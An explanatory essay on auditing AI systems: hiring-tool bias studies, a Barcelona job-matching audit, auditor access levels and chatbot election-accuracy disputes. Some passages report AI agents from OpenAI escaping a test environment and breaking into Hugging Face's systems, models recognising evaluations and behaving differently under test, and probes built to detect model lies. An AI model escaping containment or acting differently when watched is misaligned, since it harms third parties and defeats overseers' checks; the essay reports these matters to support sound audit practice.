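Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. The average position had 2,404 applications, so an applicant without a recommendation was unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

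Over all positions together, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested the positions one at a time. They flagged a position if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was also statistically significant on a two-sample z-test:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[ *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

*s*₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, *s*₂ is that of the group being compared, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A *z* of at least 1.96 counts as significant. Suppose a model recommends 180 of 300 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75 and *z* is about 2.6, so the test flags the position. If the model instead recommends 72 of 120 white applicants and 18 of 40 Black applicants, the ratio is still 0.75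 but *z* is about 1.7, so the test does not flag the position.

The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They also corrected for the large number of tests.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Flagged before correction | 136 | 75 | 46 | 17 |
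| Flagged after correction | 82 | 47 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of tested positions flagged after correction | 10.62% | 5.32% | 0.80% | 0.46% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

The 82 positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants received 39,986 applications from that group. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of those applications would have passed. The average gap is about 29 percentage points, so few of these positions can have been borderline cases. For Asian applicants, the same calculation gives 29,320 additional recommendations.

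About a tenth of the positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. This may be partly because the test can more easily detect a gap of a given size in a position with many applicants.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, explains why the pooled result differs from the results for single jobs with the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rejects them for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. The researchers' results suggest that dilution mattered more than cancellation. Only four positions had a significant adverse impact on white applicants, so strong reversals in favour of another group seem to have been rare.

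The summary also gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to flagged positions, but 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to those positions. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one flagged position was 30.7%.

Grouping the positions by occupation would also have hidden most of the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but one in six of the positions tested failed even after correction. The average fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

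Comparing applicants by sex alone flagged few positions, 17 for women and one for men. Grouping them by both race and sex gave larger figures. The positions flagged for Black women received 43.8% of Black women's applications, and those flagged for Black men received 35.4% of Black men's. Some of that increase comes from the method, because comparing each subgroup with the most selected one becomes a stricter test as the number of subgroups grows.

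### Why earlier studies of the same vendor found no problem

Staff at pymetrics had already published an analysis of 60 jobs at 26 employers. They calculated an impact ratio for each job but reported only averages. The average impact ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one job in ten would have been below 0.8, although some of that spread must have been due to chance. The reassuring average was therefore compatible with what Bommasani and colleagues later found.

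Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, asked the researchers about the difference, and Bana mainly pointed to the averaging. She added that the earlier study covered far fewer positions, some of them overseas, where US employment law might not apply. The point about overseas positions applies to the new study as well. Only 16% of its applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London.

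The other earlier study, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), was a commissioned audit. Four of its eight authors were from Northeastern University and carried out the audit, and the other four worked for pymetrics. The company paid the university the full grant before the auditors delivered their findings. The contract allowed them to publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems.

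The auditors examined the code behind seven completed models and had the full data for one of them. They confirmed that the software applied the four-fifths rule as pymetrics described and did not train on race or sex. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the training data, and failed. As a further safeguard, before a model went live, a data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second had to review it. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed.

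Both this result and the later one can be right, because the audit covered only tests before launch. In those tests, pymetrics ran each model on a reference group, typically of more than 10,000 earlier players, with equal proportions from each racial and gender group. The people who later applied for a particular job could be quite different. For example, a model might recommend 60% of the white players and 50% of the Black players in the reference group, a ratio of 0.83, but 60% and 40% of the actual applicants, a ratio of 0.67.

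Wilson and colleagues recognised this risk and considered the company's regular checks on live models a reasonable safeguard. Those checks were outside the audit's agreed scope, so the auditors relied on a safeguard they had not examined. They had also agreed not to assess intersectional groups such as Black women, and they did not investigate whether the games predict performance at work.

Even a check on every live model could have missed the problem, because one model's result could combine several jobs. The later data contain 555 models and 1,746 positions, an average of about three positions per model. New York City's official guidance on audits of hiring tools also appears to let a vendor merge data from different employers.

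Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, had the results of live screening but could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well.

### Limits of the job-by-job results

About 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to infer it. They expect their figures to understate the total number of people affected, since many positions had too few answers about race to test. That seems right for the total, but the percentages could be too high or too low.

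The study did not measure job validity, meaning whether a high score on the games predicts good work. Nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have done well, or how accurately the models matched what employers wanted. An employer could still argue that a model with an adverse impact was job-related. The researchers also could not see how recruiters used the recommendations, although they think a rejection by the model was usually final.

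Applicants chose where to apply, so Black and white applicants for the same finance job may have differed in age, country or experience, and their game results may reflect some of those differences. Bana told Smith that the study contains no causal evidence. She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. A balloon-popping game that measures willingness to take risks, for instance, may give different results for someone who has been poor. The models also learn from each employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse.

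### Rejection from every job

A job-by-job analysis still can't show whether the same people are rejected each time. If two employers each recommend half the applicants from every racial group, they might reject the same people or quite different ones.

Among applicants to four pymetrics positions, 10% received no recommendation. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the four decisions were unrelated, only about 3% of applicants would be rejected for all four. Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate. At every number of applications, they found more people rejected for every position they applied to than expected. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. Although that is only about 21 people, unrelated decisions would hardly ever produce that many.

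One likely reason is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so an applicant who played badly once could carry those results into every application during that time. In addition, 42 models served more than one employer, although few people applied to two employers with the same model.

The researchers compared this with an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, total rejections were about as common as they would be if the decisions were unrelated. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ, and a weak applicant can expect several rejections even from employers that share no software. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicant quality. Some of the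 excess rejections at pymetrics probably come from the shared system and some from real differences between applicants, but there isn't enough data to determine the proportions.

The researchers also had pymetrics score a sample of past applicants with 495 of its models, which produced results for 939 people. Each of them would have received at least 52 recommendations. The researchers then drew applications from a more realistic set of related jobs. An applicant needed to apply for 25 of these to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 1 in 1,000, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

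### Seven stages in Barcelona

Hiring for a single job also involves several decisions. If a group has an impact ratio of 0.9 at each of three successive stages, its overall ratio is 0.73, even though every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule. A later stage can offset a disparity at an earlier one. In Connecticut, 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white candidates. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that the higher promotion rate for Black candidates did not defeat the claims of Black employees who had failed the test.

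Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a whole process of this kind at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which matches registered job seekers with vacancies. Galdón-Clavell leads Eticas, the firm that carried out the audit, as part of a research project with EU funding. The data consist of about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. The process has seven stages:

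1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms and filters, without recording them.
4. The analyst searches a commercial platform, TalentClue, whose filters include sex and age. The vendor does not disclose how it matches and ranks candidates.
5. The platform returns some profiles, and nobody records whom it left out.
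6. The analyst chooses a shortlist, without written criteria or reasons.
7. The employer interviews and hires. The agency does not systematically collect the results.

Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. Shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job, and for one age group, look different.

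| Share shortlisted | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women did about as well as men in part-time and low-paid jobs and worse in other jobs. In real estate and architecture, they made up 27.0% of the candidates matched with vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. The agency also matched women with vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower than for men, and it was lower for women within 15 of 20 sectors.

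Galdón-Clavell presents the contrast between equal hiring and unequal shortlisting as evidence of what a pooled audit misses. But the comparison changes both the stage and the set of jobs, because the equal figure covers hires in all jobs while the unequal ones cover shortlists in some. Pooled shortlisting rates also showed a gap between women and men, which was large in 2017, so an auditor who pooled all jobs but looked one stage earlier would have noticed a gap. The hiring figure is also less certain, because the agency did not systematically learn what employers decided.

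Differences between the candidates, the platform's filtering and the analysts' choices were all possible causes, and the data were not enough to separate them. The records did not include skills, qualifications or work experience. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs because the analysts do the matching. That argument seems too strong, because analysts may follow preferences that candidates have expressed.

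If the agency saved each search and the list of eligible people it left out, an auditor could see whether women disappeared at stage 5 or stage 6. In her interview with Smith, Bana suggests that employers let a random set of applicants past the first screen and see how they perform, which would also test whether the screen is useful.

Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The cause may be exclusion, low registration or a cut-off in the data that the auditors received.

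#### The figures for non-binary candidates

Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates in 10 of 285 pairings (3.51%), compared with 11.89% for men. The 95% confidence interval for the non-binary rate runs from about 1.9% to 6.3%. Even the upper end gives an impact ratio of only 0.53, so on this calculation chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

However, the calculation treats the 285 results as independent. They appear to be pairings rather than people, so the same person could account for many of them. In an extreme case, if they came from 40 people who each had the same result every time, the effective sample size would be 40 and the interval would widen to roughly 1% to 14%, which includes the men's rate. An auditor should therefore report how many different people are in a small group.

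The audit also reports that the agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers. This adds little evidence, because the agency forwarded Spanish candidates in only 0.518% of pairings. At that rate, the 285 pairings with non-binary candidates would produce no forwarded candidates about 23% of the time.

Some published counts need checking for the same reason. The audit puts the group from outside the EU at 242 and the share of that group forwarded to employers at 0.077%, which would be less than one person. Perhaps one figure is based on people and the other on pairings. Galdón-Clavell treats the results for both non-binary and foreign candidates as indicative only.

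### Change between audits

An audit's unit of analysis also includes the period it covers. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 points in 2022. Over the same years, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, possibly because more candidates competed for each vacancy.

A fall in the overall rate shrinks the gap in percentage points even if women's relative chances stay the same. Assuming equal numbers of women and men, the 2017 figures imply an impact ratio of about 0.69. If that ratio had not changed, the gap in 2022 would have been about 3.2 points. The actual gap of 1.3 points implies a ratio of about 0.87, so women's relative chances improved, but by less than the fall from 6.5 to 1.3 suggests.

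An auditor who used the four-fifths rule would have reported adverse impact in 2017 and none in 2022, although the agency had no record of retraining a model or of any deliberate repair. An audit in either year alone would not have shown which way the gap was moving. An average over all five years would not have described the service that women used in either 2017 or 2022. The audit of pymetrics is similarly limited, since Wilson and colleagues made no claims about the company's practices before or after the summer of 2020.

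Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous monitoring between formal audits. Eticas evaluates such systems commercially, so it could gain from this advice, but the figures still support repeated measurement. Candidates, vacancies and analysts' habits can change even if the software stays the same. Bana also advises employers to recheck their screening regularly, because the work they hire for may change faster than the algorithm does.

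More frequent checks each use less data. Barcelona Activa recorded about 8,300 pairings a month. If half were women and the shortlisting rate was 9%, the margin of error on one month's gap would be about 1.2 points either way, and wider if the same people appeared repeatedly. A gap of 1.3 points would barely exceed that margin. With a full year's data, the margin would be less than half a point. The agency could check monthly figures for sudden jumps and use yearly ones to judge the trend, keeping the same stages, job types and groups each time so the results are comparable.

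## External audits and the access they need

The auditors in Barcelona could follow a gap over five years because they had the agency's records. An external auditor usually starts with what any member of the public can see. To see more, the auditor needs the organisation's consent, a court order or a law.

### Seven forms of access

Anyone can type a question into a chatbot and check the answer. Cen and Alur value this kind of evidence because the auditor writes the question, so a wrong answer clearly comes from the system. But an auditor can't learn from public queries how many real users ask the question, or why the system got it wrong. Such queries also work badly for services that the public can't use directly. An outsider could send the retail chain invented job applications, but would see only which ones got a reply, and wouldn't know whether the software or a recruiter had rejected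 the rest.

A test account simulates a user with a history. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, used one account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They viewed mainly political posts through these accounts and recorded more than 4,000 of them in over 200 hours. This method shows exactly what a service delivers to one kind of user, but two accounts are too few to show what voters in general saw.

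Donated data come from real users, who export their histories or install a browser extension that records what they see. Volunteers aren't a random sample, and some posts disappear before anyone collects them. Users can also contribute their judgement, as 22 public school educators in Hawaiʻi did in workshops that Zhao, Cha and colleagues ran for *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026). One ChatGPT answer in the paper describes Captain Cook's welcome, growing tensions and his tragic death, but leaves out that he tried to kidnap the island's ruling chief and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. A tester who checked each sentence for accuracy might have passed it. Auditors can use reports like this to decide what to test for, but not to estimate an error rate.

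A programming interface, or API, lets the auditor's software send thousands of queries and control settings such as the randomness of the answers. It is the cheapest way to test a chatbot, but few members of the public use chatbots through an API. The chatbot's website and app can add hidden instructions, filters and search tools. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a paper on health questions, notes that researchers can't fully reproduce that environment through the API.

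Decision logs record what a system did to real people. Bommasani and colleagues needed them to count the positions at which pymetrics disadvantaged Black applicants. Logs don't show what would have happened to the same person under a different name, and they contain only what the organisation chose to record. Chatbot companies mostly keep their logs private but sometimes publish a summary. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, of 250,000 conversations analysed with its chatbot Claude, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% users asked whom or what to vote for. An outsider could use such figures to choose realistic test questions, but can't check the figures themselves.

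A model's internals include its weights (the numbers set in training), its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer) and its gradients (how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly). An auditor can use gradients to search directly for inputs that make the system fail. But an auditor who examined the internals of the retail chain's screener would learn nothing from them about the cut-off of 60 or what recruiters do with the scores.

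Documents and staff can fill that gap. They are usually the only way to learn which label the developer chose, where the training cases came from and what the company's own tests found. But they can be wrong or out of date, like Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check.

### Whether queries are enough

Auditors who can only query a system and read its answers have black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this access can't support a rigorous audit. Three of the 21 authors work at Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models and so has an interest in better access.

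Their argument is that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors pick ones that seem relevant and can miss failures that ordinary tests don't trigger. Suppose a fault makes the screener reject every résumé containing a phrase found in one résumé in 10,000. An auditor who sends 5,000 typical résumés has a 61% chance of never triggering it.

An auditor who can only query a system also can't tell which part of it produced an answer. When a chatbot gives a safe answer, the model may be safe, or a filter may have blocked a dangerous answer. The difference matters to anyone who uses the model without the filter. A company that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Finally, explanations of a decision that rely only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to see the system's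 internals and to have what they call "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documentation, training data and internal test results.

Cen and Alur treat query access as the minimum and are less enthusiastic about inspecting a model's internals. An auditor can reuse the same queries after the vendor replaces the model, whereas an inspection of the old model's internals would be useless. They accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, so the two papers disagree mainly about how often an auditor needs more than query access.

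Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks, called probes, to stand in for the auditor in three tasks. They varied each probe's size, its number of queries and how much of the audited model it could access.

| Task | Seeing more of the model | More data | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
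| Detect swapped answers | AUROC rises by about 0.19 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detect lies | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one internal layer, then barely | AUROC rises by 0.17 without internals, 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 |

AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

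The first task was to measure the gap between the average predictions for two groups, for each of 1,650 small classifiers. That gap is a property of the outputs, so access to the models' internals added little. In the second task, the developer secretly returned the model's answer to a different input. A probe given only the yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. Even with access to every layer, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, based on adding up the published increases.

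The third task used replies from four language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internals scored 0.90, slightly worse than one with 100 transcripts and a single internal layer (0.92). A probe with both 3,000 transcripts and internal access scored 0.98. But a lie detector is useful only if it works on new types of lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested the best-equipped probes on these, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some types more access lowered the score.

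The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and the probes learned from over 1,000 models whose answers the researchers already knew, which no real auditor has. An auditor comparing two groups' selection rates, both near 50%, needs about 4,800 queries per group to estimate the difference to within two percentage points. A company can therefore frustrate a fairness audit just by limiting queries. For that kind of audit, I expect most auditors would gain more from a higher query limit than from access to the weights. An auditor who suspects a hidden trigger or a dishonest company has a much stronger case for seeing the model's internals, and one who suspects a proxy target needs the documents.

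### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

Companies that refuse access often cite privacy. This is a serious concern for logs and donated data, but it can't justify blocking tests with invented people, which involve no personal data. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of researchers at New York University who were collecting political advertisements through volunteers' browsers. The company cited its privacy obligations under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission, but the Commission replied that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research.

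An organisation can also keep the data and run the auditor's code itself, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports. The auditor then receives only totals, although a total for three people may still identify them. The auditor also has to trust the organisation to run the code honestly.

The usual objection to sharing a model's weights is that somebody could copy them, exposing trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any procedure on a model through an interface that never releases the weights, or at a secure site, under a contract. They also report that Google told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Goyal and colleagues' results support Google's claim for measuring gaps between groups but contradict it for detecting swapped answers. Query access also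 carries some risk, because people have used queries to copy a model's abilities and extract its training data.

Companies and agencies also fear that people will game a system once they know how it works. An applicant who knows which words raise a screening tool's score will add them. This is a good reason not to publish a fraud model's weights, but a poor reason to withhold them from an auditor bound by confidentiality.

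If auditors publish every test question, others can repeat the test, but the company can also prepare for those questions. Auditors can publish most of the questions and keep the rest for the retest.

### A dispute about chatbots and voting

In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voting logistics. NPR reported in November that 14% of the answers from October were wrong or outdated. The share was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web version.

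Meta had made a similar objection in 2024. For Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, election officials and other experts rated 130 answers that five models gave through their APIs, and judged about half inaccurate. A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use Meta AI rather than Llama 2, a model for developers. Proof News accepted that chatbots might do better or worse than the APIs, but added that developers build many apps on these APIs, so voters may be using them without knowing it.

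Anthropic's explanation is plausible. In 2024 its pop-up directing voters to an outside website did not appear through the API. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, announces that registration deadlines and voting locations from the nonprofit Democracy Works now appear directly in ChatGPT. An API test would probably miss this information, as would a test of the website in early October.

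But the consumer version can also be worse. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the website, within seconds of each other. All seven were less accurate on the website, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The largest gap was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story. The correlation between the API and website rankings of the systems averaged only 0.52. But the researchers had switched off web search for ChatGPT and Claude, and search matters a great deal for questions about this year's deadlines. They also couldn't confirm that the API and the website used the same version of each model.

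The difference between API and website results can even change direction between versions of one product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 long conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Harmful behaviour from ChatGPT-4o, such as encouraging the delusion, was nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website. For ChatGPT-5, the website was somewhat worse. One API model's behaviour also reversed within two months, without a change of name. Auditors therefore can't estimate what users see by adjusting an API result.

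A separate test gives some idea of how typical the 14% is. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put voting questions from ten states to six models in June 2026. They queried five through the API, with web search on, and typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand. Of the English answers, 12% were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need. The share of accurate, complete answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. They chose states with recent rule changes or controversies, so these rates may be worse than the national ones. They asked each question once per language, and they acknowledge that the API may lack safeguards in the consumer product.

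The nonprofit's web results are evidence against Anthropic's explanation, but how strong depends on how many questions it asked. If Claude had got 17 of 50 web answers wrong, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 48%. Sending the same questions by both routes on the same day, several times each, would largely settle whether the explanation is right.

An audit on behalf of voters should test the free website or app with its default settings, because that is what most voters use. States United's *AI and Elections* used a free ChatGPT account, an incognito session and an account with a browsing history. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, a study of German state elections in 2024, concluded that API access doesn't allow fully realistic investigations. An API test is still useful to a firm that wants to build a voting app,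 although the finished app would need its own test. A company that sells API access can't reasonably call an API test meaningless, but headlines about "Claude" or "ChatGPT" should describe the version the public sees.

### What outside researchers may legally do

Testing the public version can break its terms of service, which often forbid automated queries or false accounts. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours and warn anyone reusing their software to check the terms. A company that objects can close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

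In the United States, researchers also feared prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and prosecutors could argue that this covered breaking a website's terms. Sandvig and other researchers sued the government in 2016 over plans to test websites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that breaking a website's terms for such a test would not by itself violate the Act. The next year, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court limited the Act to people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits, so some risk remains.

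In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in which AI companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow disclosure rules. The promise would bind only the companies that made it, and it would give researchers little protection if the company alone decided who was acting in good faith.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data. Platforms have had to share publicly accessible data since 2023. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) reports that detailed rules for non-public data followed in July 2025 and that the portal for requests opened that October. National regulators oversee the process, and researchers must disclose their funding, conflicts of interest and plans for handling the data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which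 researchers need data to win grants but need money and legal help to apply for the data.

So far the right has worked poorly. Platforms delay or refuse requests, and researchers struggle to specify the data they need when they don't know what a company holds. Bekavac and Mayer looked up the posts from their test accounts in Meta's and TikTok's official research tools and found that up to about half were missing. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 pieces of data, of which the research API offered 100 and the research website 14. Researchers could detect these gaps only by using test accounts, which may conflict with the platforms' research terms.

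The European Commission has fined X €120 million, partly over access for researchers, and has reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. Both companies have revised what they count as public data since Bekavac and Mayer collected their data, so the gaps may have changed. The Act gives these rights only for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they don't help anyone auditing a résumé screener or a city's welfare model.

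### Public auditors with legal powers

State audit offices are external auditors with a legal right to an agency's records, and they can question its staff. In April 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the state's technology office and four agencies, which deal with ageing, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. The audit concluded that central guidance and oversight of AI were inadequate and that the state had no inventory of the AI it used. State law requires the head of an audited agency to report within 180 days which recommendations the agency has carried out and why it has not carried out the others, a response that hardly any university group or newspaper can demand.

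That audit examined whether the state had rules and records, so it could not show whether a particular system made more mistakes about some people than others. An agency with an excellent policy could still use a biased model. An inventory is still a sensible place to start, because auditors need to know which systems exist. The Comptroller has also reviewed how New York City enforces its audit law for hiring tools.

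### Who pays, who publishes and who checks the auditor

Auditors with good access often depend on the organisation they are auditing. The pymetrics auditors had unusually favourable terms, with full payment in advance and a right to publish. The terms were much tighter for a recent inquiry into OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers probably learned things on site that no outsider could have, but readers can't tell what the company removed.

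Public money doesn't guarantee publication either. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit by their organisation, Eticas, of a Latin American government's system for predicting risks to children. The system scored 3.9 million children, and the audit found that in practice it detected poverty. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but nobody has released it. Bekavac and Mayer report that some platforms ask to see draft publications before release, even when the access rights are meant for independent research. A contract should settle beforehand what the auditor may publish and when, and limit the client to correcting facts and protecting specific secrets.

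In finance, public bodies such as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board check the auditors. AI auditing has no comparable body with general authority. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a survey in which only 37% of self-described practitioners in the field had ever taken part in an audit. Until such a body exists, the best check is for auditors to release enough for others to repeat the work. Proof News published its questions, answers and ratings, and Wang and colleagues released their testing software.

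A system that behaves differently under test can mislead even an honest auditor, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. A company could set its AI service to recognise an auditor's account and respond differently. Some language models can also distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, even though nobody planned this. Ordinary accounts, unannounced tests and realistic questions make an audit harder to recognise. An auditor with access to the logs can also compare the test answers with those that real users received.

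### Where audits are rare

Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over the past decade. The count includes both commissioned and external work, and under the strictest definition it falls to ten to fifteen. They found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, and a British government study found 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom.

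The count comes from a search done for the paper and excludes unpublished audits. A few more reports would hardly change the comparison between the number of audits and the number of firms, though the two counts measure different things.

Some existing audits needed unusual access. To audit a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina, university researchers reconstructed it from its published methodology. They found that its training data was contaminated. In Buenos Aires, a constitutional challenge led to court-ordered examinations of a facial recognition system that the law restricted to a list of fugitives. The examiners found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list.

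Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the shortage on a lack of funding, and urge development banks and foundations to require independent evaluation of the AI projects they fund. Eticas would probably win some of that work, but the proposal makes sense where a funder can refuse to pay until auditors get access. Funding would not always be enough. Amnesty International had the resources to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link residents' records, but it tried and failed to get access. It published its methodology and human rights findings instead.

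## Internal audits and findings that managers can act on

Internal auditors can use records the organisation already holds, question the people who built the system, and examine it before anyone depends on it. Amnesty International, working from outside, never got access to Samagra Vedika. However, internal auditors work for the organisation they are judging.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a widely cited procedure for internal audits. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, including Timnit Gebru, who had co-written "Gender Shades". The team drew on practices from the aircraft, medical device and finance industries, and warned that the work would be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

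The audit takes place before launch and assesses the system against whatever ethical principles the organisation has adopted. The paper's example is an imaginary consultancy with two clients. One wants a tool for screening reports of possible child abuse, and the other wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles.

### The five stages

| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents it leaves |
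|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, and interview them | Map of the people involved, interview notes, first list of possible failures |
| Artifact collection | Gather the records of development | Checklist of records, model cards, datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the product fail | Test results, risk chart |
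| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles | Repair plan, design history file, summary report |

During scoping, the product team hands over its plans and the principles it means to follow. The auditors do little work on the product itself and look instead for problems with similar products elsewhere. A review board that includes outside experts and people from marginalised groups considers the project. Mistakes by the child-abuse tool could lead to a death or break up a family, while the photo booth seems unlikely to do anything worse than annoy a customer.

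The auditors then interview engineers and managers, because decisions that are sensible individually can cause a failure together. They also start listing possible failures at this stage. For example, the booth would exclude some autistic people, who may express emotions differently, and customers from cultures with different customs about smiling.

An artifact is any record from the product's development. A model card describes how developers built a model, what they intended it for and how it performs for different groups, and a datasheet provides similar information about a data set. If a record is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or require the product team to. The booth's model card includes a warning that somebody might misuse the detector by treating a smile as proof of happiness. The datasheet covers CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs used to develop the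 detector, which the paper reports as 85.8% darker-skinned and 14.2% lighter-skinned. Those figures are probably reversed, since celebrity collections usually consist mostly of lighter-skinned people. If so, a team that relied on them would look for more pictures of lighter-skinned people, who are already the majority.

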